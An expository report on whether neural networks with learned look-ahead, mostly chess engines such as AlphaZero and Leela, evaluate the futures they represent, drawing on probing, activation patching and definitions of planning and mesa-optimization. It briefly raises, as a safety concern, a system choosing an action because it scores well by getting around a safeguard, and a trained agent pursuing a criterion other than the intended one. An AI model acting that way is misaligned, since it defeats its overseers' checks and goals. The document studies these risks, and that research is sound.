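# Whether Learned Look-Ahead Scores Future Outcomes Against Goals

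## What it means for a network to score the futures it represents

A trained neural network has learned look-ahead when it represents future moves or states and those representations affect what it does now. This ability arises during training, if at all, rather than being programmed in, presumably because anticipating helps with the task. The best-studied cases come from games. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that a strong chess network represents moves it has not yet made.

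Representing a future doesn't necessarily involve judging it. A human player who thinks three moves ahead normally also judges whether the resulting position is good, compares it with the positions other moves lead to, and chooses a move on that basis. A trained network might do all of this or only represent the future position. The difference matters for AI safety, since a system that chooses actions by scoring their outcomes could in principle choose one that scores well because it gets around a safeguard.

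### Policies, values and search

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. A *policy* assigns a probability to each available action $a$ in a situation $s$, written $\pi(a|s)$. At the start of a chess game, a policy might give 45% to advancing the king's pawn, 40% to advancing the queen's pawn, and the rest to the other moves. The *reward* is the number the system receives after each step. In chess, a common choice is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end, so capturing a queen brings no reward in itself.

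Because reward can arrive so late, many methods also estimate a *value function*, the expected future reward. The value of a state is

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots \mid \text{start in } s \,\right]$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The action value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the system first takes action $a$ and follows the policy afterwards. With the chess rewards above and $\gamma = 1$, a position from which the policy wins 70% of games, draws 20% and loses 10% has $V = 0.6$. Giving away the queen in that position might have $Q = -0.9$. Given accurate action values for best play, choosing a move is trivial: take the one with the highest $Q$.

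Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, built chess players on exactly these quantities. They ran Stockfish 16, a conventional engine that searches through move sequences, on positions from 10 million human games and recorded its estimates as win percentages. Stockfish gives its evaluation $c$ in hundredths of a pawn, and the conversion is $100/(1+e^{-0.00368208\,c})$, so being one pawn up comes to about 59%. The researchers then trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on different targets:

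- An action-value network takes a position and a move and predicts $Q$. A small program outside the network runs it on every legal move and plays the highest.
- A state-value network predicts $V$. The program tries each legal move and plays the one that leaves the opponent worst off.
- A network trained by *behavioural cloning* predicts which move Stockfish would pick, and its training target contains no win percentages at all.

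The largest action-value network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on the site Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It is an *amortized policy*. Stockfish did the searching before training, and the network needs only one pass per candidate move during play. In *explicit search*, a programmed procedure outside the network generates possible futures and compares them during play. Monte Carlo tree search, for example, grows a tree of move sequences and mostly explores the promising branches. Search still adds a lot of strength. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, the policy network of the engine Leela Chess Zero was rated 2292 on its own and 2858 with 400 simulations of tree search.

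The format of an amortized policy's output does not show whether the policy contains *look-ahead*. The action-value network is built to score moves, and it can give a knight move 88% without representing any particular reply. The cloned network outputs only move probabilities, but its layers could still be evaluating outcomes to compute them.

### One knight sacrifice, three mechanisms

Jenner and colleagues illustrate their puzzles with a position in which White has a single winning move, knight to g6. Black's only response is to take the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. Chess players call this sequence the *principal variation*, the best line of play for both sides. If a network puts most of its probability on the knight move, at least three different mechanisms could have produced that output.

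The network could choose the knight sacrifice by recognising a pattern. During training, positions with a boxed-in king, a knight within reach of g6 and a rook free to swing across the fourth rank were usually paired with a knight sacrifice. The network would detect those features on the present board and raise the probability of the move without representing any future position.

The look-ahead could be a stored continuation. In that case, the network represents "rook to h4" as a move that comes two moves later, and that representation raises the probability of the knight move that prepares it. But nothing in the network marks the end of the line as good. The network represents the line because it followed similar positions in the training data, much as someone remembers the next bar of a familiar tune. Any evaluation behind the line happened earlier, in the games or the engine that supplied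 the data.

The network could also choose between moves by comparing scores. Suppose it represents a sacrifice and the mate that follows, and scores that line 0.99. It also represents a quiet knight retreat that leads to a level game, and scores that line 0.50. It then chooses the sacrifice because 0.99 is larger.

Watching the network play will not reliably tell these apart. Put a black bishop where it guards h4, so that the rook move no longer mates. The comparing network should now drop the sacrifice. A pattern-matching network might drop it too, if training contained enough guarded squares for "h4 is unguarded" to become part of the pattern. And a comparing network that forecasts Black's replies badly might sacrifice the knight anyway. The mechanisms come apart more cleanly when an experimenter reaches inside the network and overwrites one thing at a time:

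| Mechanism | Overwrite the representation of rook to h4 | Overwrite only the score of the mating line |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised pattern | Nothing to overwrite | Nothing to overwrite |
| Stored continuation | The sacrifice loses support | Nothing to overwrite |
| Comparison by score | The sacrifice loses support | The network retreats the knight, though it still represents the mate |

Experiments in the middle column distinguish look-ahead from pattern recognition, but only those in the right-hand column show whether the look-ahead is scored. The latter are much harder to run because the experimenter has to find the score first.

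### Information a network holds and information it uses

The usual tool for finding what a network represents is a *probe*, a small model trained to read a chosen quantity from the network's activations (the numbers its layers pass along while it processes an input). A linear probe multiplies the activations by a learned vector for each possible answer and picks the answer with the largest result. One could train such a probe on thousands of chess positions to predict the destination square of the network's move after next. If the probe succeeds on new positions, either the activations contain that information or the probe can compute it from them. To check how much the probe computes itself, researchers train a second probe on the raw input, or on an untrained copy of the network, and compare the two probes' accuracy.

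A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses. Testing for use requires an intervention. The standard one is *activation patching*, which replaces part of a network's activations with those from another input to measure that part's causal effect. In the knight example, the experimenter runs the network on the original position and on a copy where a bishop guards h4. She then repeats the original run, but with the activation for the square h4 taken from the second run. If the probability of the sacrifice drops sharply, the network was relying on something stored in that activation.

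Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, ran both tests on the same material and got different answers. They had language models complete rhyming couplets, in which a first line ending in "fright" should be followed by a second ending in something like "night". Linear probes used the activations at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, to predict that line's last word, which came on average eight tokens (words or pieces of words) later. In the largest model of each of three families (Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3), the probe did clearly better at the line break than one token later. The probe results suggest that all three models plan their rhymes at the line break.

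Ma and Rui replaced the activation at the line break with one from a prompt that called for a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line switched to the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the line break had almost no effect at any layer. Those two models still relied on the rhyme word itself, and patching there did change the rhyme. Attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between positions, probably copies information about the rhyme word to the line break, where a probe can detect it but later computation doesn't use it. The 63% figure is unreliable because it rests on only five pairs of prompts, with rates from 40% to 90% between pairs, but the contrast with near zero looks solid.

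Ma and Rui used linear probes, and in two of their three largest models they found information that had almost no effect at the place where they found it. This weakens the view, recorded in Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), that a linear probe reveals features the network uses, while a more complex probe risks inferring features it does not use.

Patching results can be hard to interpret. When Ma and Rui patched single attention heads (the units that do the copying) at Gemma's line break, no head had a measurable effect, but patching five together switched the rhyme 46% of the time. A null result from one component therefore proves little. A positive result can also be ambiguous, since a patch moves everything stored at the chosen place. If patching the square h4 ruins the sacrifice, the network may have lost the future rook move, a score for the line, or just the fact that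 the square is safe. Gemma demonstrably uses the rhyme as a constraint on a future word, but the experiment doesn't show that it assigns the rhyme a score.

### Planning, internal goals and mesa-optimizers

Three papers define what a network must do to count as planning or optimizing. The definitions overlap a good deal and differ mostly over evaluation.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Earlier definitions of planning in reinforcement learning require an explicit world model, a component that predicts what each action leads to. This network has none, so they used a looser characterisation, in which an agent plans if it forms plans (sequences of potential future actions), evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced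 by them when it acts. As evidence of evaluation, they looked for the agent to avoid or improve bad plans.

Bush and colleagues consider their characterisation very similar to older ones, including one from neuroscience that defines planning as choosing actions "in terms of the desirability of their outcomes", but the two differ more on evaluation than this suggests. A network can predict the consequence that a route runs into a wall without judging one open route better than another, which requires a criterion such as the number of steps. A network that abandons blocked routes and keeps whatever remains would show the revisions that Bush and colleagues look for, but it might never have scored anything. They describe their evidence for evaluation as qualitative, and their interventions test whether the plans steer behaviour.

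Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, put the criterion at the centre. A policy is *planning towards internally-represented goals*, in their phrase, if it consistently selects behaviours by predicting whether they will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Their worked example is PlaNet, an agent with a learned transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and a learned reward model, which predicts the reward in a state. At each step PlaNet generates many action sequences of length $H$, uses the transition model to predict where each one leads, and scores it by the total reward it expects along the way:

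$$\text{score}(a_t,\dots,a_{t+H}) = \sum_{k} \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_k \mid a_t,\dots,a_{t+H} \,\right]$$

The agent then refines its proposals towards the better sequences. Its transition model predicts outcomes, and a separate reward model scores them. Ngo and colleagues point out that if the reward model is systematically biased, a better transition model can make outcomes worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal. They argue that a single network with no such labelled parts could plan this way implicitly, in its weights and activations, and they call the extent to which existing networks do so an important open question.

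The oldest and strictest definition comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). It reserves the word *optimizer* for a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A *mesa-optimizer* is a trained model that fits this description, and its *mesa-objective* is the criterion it actually uses, which may differ from the one its developers trained it on. Behaviour cannot establish whether a model meets this definition or what its mesa-objective is. A bottle cap, for example, reliably keeps water in the bottle because a person optimized its design, but the cap does no optimizing itself. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish the mesa-objective from the *behavioral objective*, which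 an observer would infer from behaviour alone. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Hubinger called optimization "notoriously difficult to define" and said that the paper's definition was deliberately mechanistic.

As one example, they guessed that a straightforward network able to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally. Ruoss and colleagues have since trained a network that plays very well without a search program, although it learned by imitating Stockfish's evaluations and not by trial and error. Strong play alone does not show whether the network is doing such a search internally.

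The knight sacrifice shows where the definitions differ. A network with a stored continuation forms a plan and acts on it, so it meets two of Bush and colleagues' requirements. Whether it meets their evaluation requirement depends on how much "predicting consequences" has to include. It fails the other two definitions because it doesn't favour any outcome or search for one. A second network, which represents only the mating line, scores it 0.99, and plays any line that scores above 0.9, fits Bush and colleagues' characterisation and, on a natural reading, Ngo and colleagues' definition. It probably doesn't meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition, since checking one candidate against a threshold is hardly a search.

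### The five conditions

The question "Does the network plan?" is therefore too coarse for assessing the evidence. This report uses the following five conditions, drawn from the three definitions, though none of the papers states them as a set.

1. The network represents a future: a move, state or outcome that has not yet happened.
2. That future has a score, an internal quantity for how good it is.
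3. The network compares alternatives by their scores.
4. The score causes the choice.
5. Behaviour follows when the criterion changes.

The first condition comes from Bush and colleagues' requirement that an agent form plans. The second combines their evaluation requirement with the favoured outcomes of Ngo and colleagues. The third is the relevant part of Hubinger and colleagues' search. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses the term "branch-aware" for this, meaning that a good planner considers several futures and compares them before it commits. The fourth tightens Bush and colleagues' requirement that plans influence action, because a plan can influence behaviour even when its score does not. The fifth reflects the idea, common to Ngo and Hubinger, that a goal is a distinct part of the system. A system that meets all five conditions is a *consequentialist evaluator*, which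 chooses actions by predicting their outcomes and scoring those outcomes by a criterion.

Each condition can hold without the next. A network can represent a future without scoring it, as with the stored continuation, or score a future without comparing it with another, as the threshold player does. It can also score two lines, rank them correctly, and still choose its move through a separate pattern-matching pathway. This is a realistic possibility wherever developers train one network both to pick a move and to estimate who is winning, since the estimate may need the ranking even when the move does not. A probe would then find correctly ordered scores for both lines, but this would not show why the network chose its move.

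The difference between the last two conditions is the most subtle. A network could learn the label 0.99 for this particular mating line and a separate label for every other line it represents. The labels would cause its choices, but they would not come from a common criterion. If the developers began to reward losing quickly, training would have to rewrite the labels one by one. In a network with a common criterion, a single change to that criterion would reorder the choices in thousands of positions, including positions the network had never encountered.

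The relevant criterion is the network's own, which may differ from the one its developers intended. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it may head for the red objects. The agent does not fail the fifth condition just by ignoring the doors, since it may be faithfully following a criterion other than the intended one. Researchers can test this by changing the criterion the agent scores by and checking whether its route changes too.

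The conditions need not be met in order, since the action-value network of Ruoss and colleagues computes scores, but no one has shown that it represents futures. A system that fails the conditions can still be harmful. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not know whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. A policy that copied a ruthless planner closely enough would behave ruthlessly without evaluating anything itself, at least in situations like those it was trained on. It should lack the ability to work out a new route to the same goal in an unfamiliar situation, and the fourth and fifth conditions are meant to detect that ability.

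## How training by search puts evaluated outcomes into a policy, and what the value head does

Most of the chess networks that researchers have tested for look-ahead learned their moves from a search program. The program generated, scored and compared possible futures, and training then fitted the network to the moves that scored best. A consequentialist evaluator therefore helped produce these policies, but it doesn't follow that the policies contain one.

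The method comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go entirely by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) reported in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that it started from random play, knowing only the rules, and overtook the 2016 champion version of Stockfish after four hours, with about 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating the games. The network that Jenner and colleagues studied comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero.

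### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaZero has a single network with two outputs:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here $s$ is the position and $\theta$ the network's weights. The vector $\mathbf{p}$ gives a probability for each move. The search uses it as a *prior*, a first guess at which moves are worth exploring. The *value head* outputs $v$, a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the result of the game for the player to move.

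Before each move of a training game, the program runs 800 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation starts at the current position and walks down the tree of positions that earlier simulations built. At every position on the way it takes the move with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + c\,p(a|s)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b n(s,b)}}{1+n(s,a)}$$

where $n(s,a)$ counts the earlier simulations that took move $a$ from $s$, $Q(s,a)$ is the average value those simulations found, and $c$ is a constant. This is the *PUCT* rule. Its first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves that the prior likes and the search has neglected, and it shrinks as a move collects visits.

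When a simulation reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet, it stops and runs the network once. The output $\mathbf{p}$ becomes the prior for the new position's moves, and $v$ becomes the position's score. The program then carries that score back up the path, adding one visit to every move and updating each average $Q$. It flips the score's sign at alternate levels because what is good for White is bad for Black. If the simulation reaches the end of a game, the program uses the real result instead of $v$.

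Averaging is unusual for a chess program. Engines in the Stockfish tradition use minimax, which assumes that each side picks its best move and passes a single position's score to the top of the search tree. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits a neural network better because the network's errors tend to cancel, whereas minimax passes the largest misjudgement up the tree.

After 800 simulations, the program divides the visit counts at the current position by their total. The result, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, is a probability distribution over moves, and in training games the program draws its move from it. (In matches it simply plays the most visited move.) It also adds some random noise to the prior at the current position, so that the search sometimes examines moves the network would have dismissed. When the game ends with result $z$ (1, 0 or −1), training adjusts the weights to reduce

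$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c'\,\|\theta\|^2$$

The squared error pulls the value estimate towards the actual result. The middle term, a cross-entropy, pulls the policy towards the visit distribution, and the last term penalizes large weights. The updated network then guides search in the next games, which should produce better visit counts.

The game result $z$ appears only in the value term of the loss, so the policy is not trained directly on whether a move won. Wins affect the policy indirectly, through the value head, the averages $Q$ and the visit counts.

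### What the visit counts encode

Visit counts look like an odd thing to imitate. The search has computed a value for each move it tried, and training discards those values and keeps a tally of how often the search looked. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, explained why this works. They showed that the visit distribution approximates the solution to

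$$\bar{\pi} = \arg\max_{y}\left[\,\sum_a Q(s,a)\,y(a) \;-\; \lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}(p, y)\right]$$

where $y$ ranges over all probability distributions over the available moves. The sum is the expected value of a move drawn from $y$. The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p,y)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{y(a)}$, which is zero when $y$ equals the prior and grows without limit as $y$ abandons a move that the prior supports. So $\bar\pi$ gets as much value as it can without straying too far from what the network already believed. The weight on the penalty is

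$$\lambda_N = c\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{|\mathcal{A}|+N}$$

for $N$ simulations and $|\mathcal{A}|$ available moves. It falls as the search goes on, so longer searches trust the values more and the prior less. The maximisation has a neat solution:

$$\bar\pi(a) = \frac{\lambda_N\,p(a)}{\alpha - Q(s,a)}$$

with $\alpha$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose there are only two moves, a quiet move with a prior of 0.7 and a sacrifice with a prior of 0.3, and the search values them at 0.2 and 0.6. With a penalty weight of 0.2, $\alpha$ is about 0.684, so the quiet move gets a probability of $0.14/0.484 \approx 0.29$ and the sacrifice gets $0.06/0.084 \approx 0.71$. This policy scores 0.41 on the objective (an expected value of 0.48 minus a penalty of 0.07), while staying at the prior would score 0.32. Putting 99% on the sacrifice would raise the expected value to about 0.60, but the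 penalty of 0.52 would cancel nearly all of that.

The PUCT rule produces almost the same policy through visit counts. With $c = 1$ and the two values held fixed, a penalty weight of 0.2 corresponds to about 21 simulations. Applying the rule by hand for 21 steps gives the quiet move 6 visits and the sacrifice 15, which is again 0.29 and 0.71. After ten steps, the counts are 3 and 7. The rule then scores the quiet move at $0.2 + 0.7 \times 3.16/4 \approx 0.75$ and the sacrifice at $0.6 + 0.3 \times 3.16/8 \approx 0.72$, so the next visit goes to the quiet move even though its value is lower. Grill and colleagues proved that, in general, each visit goes to a move whose share of the visits (counting one extra per move, to avoid dividing by zero) is no larger than its share in $\bar\pi$.

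Grill and colleagues bound the gap between the two distributions by $(|\mathcal{A}|-1)/(|\mathcal{A}|+N)$, assuming that $\bar\pi$ stays constant. In a real search, it changes because the values change as the tree grows. Under the assumption, the gap is at most 3.5 percentage points for 30 legal moves and 800 simulations. They also tested the theory by replacing the visit counts with the exact solution in MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that searches in a learned model of its environment. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, the modified version did much better with 5 simulations per step and only slightly better with 50. At 5 simulations, most of the gain came from changing the training target alone. That fits the theory well, since five visits spread over up to 18 actions can only roughly approximate $\bar\pi$. The experiments covered Atari games and simulated robots but not chess, although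 the search procedure is the same.

Repeating the loop strengthens this effect. If the network learned (0.29, 0.71) perfectly and the search ran again with the same values and penalty weight, the next target would be about (0.10, 0.90). A longer search shifts the policy further in a single round, so 800 simulations would turn the original prior into roughly (0.06, 0.94).

### Scoring during training and scoring during play

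The policy in this example learns to favour the sacrifice because the sacrifice scored better. But its target contains only the probabilities 0.29 and 0.71, not the values 0.2 and 0.6 that produced them. The policy term in the loss compares the network's probabilities with the target's, and doesn't depend on how the network computes them. In the knight sacrifice from the previous section, the search would find the mate, back up a win and give most of its visits to the knight move. A network could reproduce that distribution by recognising the pattern, recalling the continuation or comparing scored lines, and the loss would be the same in each case.

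A network can learn its policy from searches that a different network scored. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes training a Leela transformer with 191 million parameters on stored games from an earlier run, without a self-play loop. In that earlier run, a different network of about 100 million parameters had searched 600 positions per move. The new policy therefore reflects outcomes that the other network's value head evaluated and that the new network may never have evaluated itself. In early experiments, playing strength was almost the same whether the stored games came from a transformer or an older convolutional network.

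The policy could still evaluate outcomes internally. Chess positions rarely repeat after the opening, so the network has to predict the search's results for boards it has never seen, and it could do this by approximating the search internally. The loss doesn't require such a mechanism, but training would favor it if it predicted the visit counts more accurately than pattern recognition could.

Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, show the same transfer of scores without any tree search. They started from a released Leela transformer, BT4, and had it play itself with a single network pass per move. After a move $a$ from position $s$ to position $s'$, they computed the *advantage*

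$$A(s,a) = \bigl(1 - v(s')\bigr) - v(s)$$

where $v$ runs from 0 to 1 and always takes the view of the player to move. Say the value head gives a player 0.60 before the move and gives the opponent 0.30 after it. The move then has an advantage of 0.10, and training makes it more probable. A penalty kept the policy close to the original network, and it used the same divergence, in the same direction, as the formula of Grill and colleagues. When the finished network is tested, it just plays its most probable move. The value head shaped that choice during training and has no part in it now.

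The gains were small. Puzzle accuracy rose by about one percentage point from 93.9%, and the strongest version gained 17 Elo points, give or take 8. (On the Elo scale, a lead of 100 points means scoring about 64% against the weaker player.) Miłosz and colleagues warn that they picked this version from many, so its margin is partly luck. In a control experiment, they trained a copy on puzzles alone, and it solved 96.8% of them but lost 258 Elo points. Solving more puzzles evidently doesn't make a network a better player, which matters because interpretability studies of these networks use tactical puzzles almost exclusively.

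### What the value head can and cannot do

In Leela's transformers, the policy head and the value head both take their input from a shared *trunk*, the stack of layers that processes the position, and neither receives the other's output. Monroe and colleagues represent the board as 64 tokens, one for each square. Their value head averages the trunk's output over the 64 squares and passes the average through two small layers to get probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. Their policy head compares every square with every other and produces a 64 × 64 grid of scores for moving a piece from one square to another. Deleting the value head from the trained network would therefore leave the policy head's move probabilities unchanged.

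The scores in that grid are unnormalised probabilities. A high score for "knight to g6" means that the search would probably visit that move often, and it need not correspond to any estimate of where the move leads. The value head does evaluate, but only the position it is given. A value of 0.99 means that the player to move is almost certainly winning. It doesn't identify the winning move, and it would be the same whether the policy then chose the knight sacrifice or a blunder. In terms of the five conditions, the value head produces a score that isn't attached to alternatives.

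Both terms of the loss shape the same shared trunk, so the trunk must contain information about who is winning, along with other concepts that humans would recognise, and the policy head can use it. The value head is much like a probe, and training shapes the trunk so that this head can predict the result. Another probe of the trunk for the expected result will therefore almost certainly succeed, but its success does not show whether the policy uses the information.

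A program can still choose moves with the value head by rating the position after each legal move, as it does with the state-value network of Ruoss and colleagues. This takes one more pass through the network for each resulting position. Monroe and colleagues assume 20 legal moves per position, a conservative average, and so calculate 152 billion arithmetic operations per move, compared with 7.6 billion for the policy head. This is an explicit one-step search in which the program generates and compares the future positions, and the network only scores them.

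Ruoss et al. and Monroe et al. measured how well the same networks play in each mode. Both tournaments fixed the rating of Ruoss et al.'s largest network at 2299, so the ratings below are roughly comparable. The percentages are the share of 10,000 puzzles each player solved.

| Network | Policy head, one pass | Value head on each successor | Tree search, 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 (56.1%) | 1992 (82.0%) | 2470 (95.6%) |
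| Leela, T82 convolutional | 2292 (88.6%) | 2418 (95.9%) | 2858 (99.6%) |
| Leela, older convolutional in Monroe and colleagues | 2096 (82.1%) | 2168 (92.5%) | not tested |
| Leela, transformer in Monroe and colleagues | 2374 (93.5%) | 2466 (97.2%) | not tested |

For every network, the value head outperforms the policy head when a program runs it on the position after each move. The difference on puzzles is especially large for AlphaZero. If the policy head already used an equally good score for each of those positions, the extra passes through the network should add little. So the policies probably don't contain a full copy of even this one-step comparison. But a partial or less accurate copy would also leave a gap, and on puzzles the gap is smallest in the strongest network.

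In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), a MuZero network trained on Ms. Pac-Man with 50 simulations per move also played better with search than without it at every stage of training tested. Longer searches helped far more in Go than in Ms. Pac-Man. Training depends on this gap between the raw policy and search, because a policy that already matched its search would have nothing left to learn from it.

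The effect of changing the scores also depends on whether the player uses search. Reversing the signs of the value head's output and the end-of-game results would make a player that uses search favor moves that lead to a loss, once the values outweighed the prior. The bare policy would keep playing the same good moves, so any criterion it follows would have to be somewhere else in the network.

### Learning from scores and learning from moves

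AlphaZero's policy learns from a search guided by its own value head, whereas Ruoss and colleagues trained their networks on Stockfish's evaluations. They gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds to evaluate each position and another 50 for each legal move, which would have taken a single processor about 24 years in total. They sorted the resulting win percentages into 128 bins and trained the networks to predict the correct bin.

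They trained networks of 9 million parameters to compare the three targets. The last row gives Kendall's $\tau$, which compares a network's complete ranking of the legal moves with Stockfish's. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Measure | Trained on action values | Trained on state values | Trained on Stockfish's chosen move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 83.3% | 77.5% | 65.7% |
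| Picked Stockfish's best move | 63.0% | 58.5% | 56.7% |
| Ranking of all moves ($\tau$) | 0.259 | 0.215 | 0.116 |

The action-value network's lead may reflect its larger training set rather than an advantage of learning scores. Each position provides an action value for every legal move, but only one state value and one best move. The full dataset therefore held 15.3 billion action values, against about 530 million of either alternative. When Ruoss and colleagues trained all three networks on equal amounts of data, the results largely confirmed that the lead had come from the extra data. They suspect that the cloned network trailed the state-value network because its target contained only the best move and no information about the others.

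That suspicion matters for AlphaZero-type policies, which also imitate moves. In the two-move example, cloning would train the network toward (0, 1), whereas the visit distribution would train it toward (0.29, 0.71). The visit distribution shows how close the runner-up came, so a policy can learn a fair amount of the search's evaluation from it without being trained on values. The cloned network's low $\tau$ shows the effect of leaving this information out of the target.

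The action-value network was trained to score all forced mates the same. Stockfish reports a forced mate as a number of moves, but Ruoss and colleagues converted every one to a win percentage of 100. In one game against a human, their 9-million-parameter network played towards a mate in five when it had a mate in three. Because such a player has no memory of its last move and doesn't favour faster wins, it can switch between winning plans and sometimes fail to win. For games on Lichess, the researchers had the program play Stockfish's choice when the top five moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish agreed. The rating of 2895 against humans therefore includes a little search at the end of won games.

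This behaviour is easy to explain if the network scores moves one at a time by the criterion in its labels. A player that kept to one winning line would have less reason to wander. The behaviour isn't strong evidence against look-ahead, though, since a network could represent both mates and rate them equal, as it was trained to do. Ruoss and colleagues say that their policy cannot explicitly plan ahead and that its success on puzzles rests entirely on good value estimates. That is true of the program around the network, but the estimates could still depend on replies represented inside the network. With the number of parameters held constant, puzzle accuracy rose from 55% with 2 layers to 81% with 16 (after an odd dip to 41% with 4) and stopped improving at 32. Ruoss and colleagues note that extra layers could let a network unroll an iterative computation such as search. But depth also helps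 with many tasks that don't involve search.

### Searchless chess networks in 2026

Searchless networks have improved since then, mostly through better architecture. In Monroe and colleagues' tournament, the transformer's policy head was rated 75 points above Ruoss and colleagues' largest network and used about 1/56 of the computation per move. Engines that added search to this transformer won three Top Chess Engine Championship events against fields that included Stockfish.

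It is harder to say how strong these players are in human terms. The 270-million-parameter network of Ruoss and colleagues scored 2895 in blitz against people and 2299 against bots on the same site. Opponents who resign lost positions may explain part of the difference, since the network then avoids endings it handles badly. *CHSM8* (2026), which introduces a chess transformer that follows written instructions about style, rates that network at 2505 against Stockfish and the smaller 136-million-parameter version at 2584. Differences of this size between rating pools make any single number unreliable. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) calls BT4 grandmaster-level from its policy alone, and reports five wins in five games against a human rated above 2100. Miłosz and colleagues seem right to prefer the more cautious "master". They point out that the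 evidence against humans consists of online blitz and those five games, and that nobody has tested such a network at classical time controls.

Explicit search still adds a great deal of playing strength. In *CHSM8*'s comparison, ChessLFM's rating rose from 1687 to 2001 when it used its own search, with about 30 times the thinking time. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives much higher April 2026 ratings for full engines, 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela with search, but these are on a separate scale, from a list made up of computer programs.

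The positions where searchless play fails are better evidence about the mechanism than its ratings are. Miłosz and colleagues tested BT4 on forced mates of different lengths and counted a puzzle as solved only if the network's top move kept the mate at every step. It solved 99.9% of mates in one, 92.6% of mates in three and 58.0% of mates in five. An exhaustive search nine half-moves deep would solve them all. An internal look-ahead with limited depth would produce this decline, but so would pattern recognition, because any particular five-move mate appears less often in training than a one-move mate.

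When BT4 missed a puzzle, the winning move was its second choice 71% of the time, so the network had usually learned much of the search's preference for that move. In a smaller Leela network, the middle layers sometimes favour a winning move that the final layer overrides.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that the largest network of Ruoss and colleagues has a rating of 2750 in ordinary chess but plays closer to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the back-rank pieces. The pieces move as usual, so a player that worked out consequences move by move should keep much of its skill. The drop suggests that this network relies heavily on familiar arrangements of pieces. It could also mean that the network compares outcomes internally but scores unfamiliar ones badly.

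## What concept probes find in AlphaZero

The Chess960 result covers only the moves a network plays, so it has two possible explanations. Researchers can also look inside the network for ideas human players use to judge a position, such as material (which pieces each side still has) or king safety. If a network scores the futures it represents, those scores might depend partly on ideas like these.

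In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, searched AlphaZero's network for more than a hundred such concepts. They studied the network without its tree search and compared copies saved over a million training steps to find when each concept appeared.

### How a concept probe works

A *concept* in this work is any function that takes a position and returns a number. "The player to move has both bishops" returns 1 or 0, and mobility returns a score for how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, an older version of the chess engine, which evaluates a position by adding up hand-written terms such as material, king safety and threats. McGrath and colleagues wrote another 116.

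The network has 20 blocks of layers, and each block outputs 16,384 activations, 256 for every square. For each concept, block and saved copy, the researchers trained a separate linear probe on about 100,000 positions from human games. For a concept with a range of values, training finds the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\bigl(w^{\top}z_n + b - c_n\bigr)^2 + \lambda\,\|w\|_1$$

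where $z_n$ holds the block's activations for position $n$ and $c_n$ is the concept's value there. The last term penalises the total size of the weights and pushes most of them to zero. Without it, a probe with 16,384 weights could fit accidental patterns in its training data. The network itself stays fixed throughout.

The researchers then scored each probe on 30,000 new positions by

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_n (c_n - \hat c_n)^2}{\sum_n (c_n - \bar c)^2}$$

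with $\hat c_n$ the probe's prediction and $\bar c$ the concept's average. Always guessing the average gives 0 and perfect prediction gives 1. At 0.75, the typical error is half the concept's standard deviation. For yes-or-no concepts, they balanced the data and rescaled the accuracy so that coin-flipping scores 0 and getting 90% right scores 0.8.

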